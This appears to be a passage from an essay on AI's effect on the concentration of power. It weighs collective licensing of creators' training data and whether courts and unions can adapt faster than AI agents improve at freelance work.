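Hazra and colleagues propose collective licensing, backed by international copyright rules, to pay creators for training data. The payments would probably be small, so collective licensing may counter concentrated power mainly by getting creators to organize. Developers would have to negotiate with a collecting society that could withhold most books or pictures, as they don't with any individual author.

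The main disagreement is over whether institutions can respond in time. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability if governments, courts and professions reform, and they want society to become more resilient to AI's harms. 80,000 Hours lists regulation and the self-interest of today's powerful people among the reasons power might stay spread out, but fears that AI will advance too fast for institutions to respond.

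Creative markets give some idea of how fast institutions move. The writers who sued Anthropic in August 2024 over copying that began in 2021 were due their first payments in late November 2026, and Hollywood's unions will renegotiate in 2030. The best AI agent's score on whole freelance projects, by contrast, rose sixteenfold in about a year. Courts and unions will have many chances to respond if organizations take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, but may have only one or two if other employers can switch as easily as Upwork's clients did.
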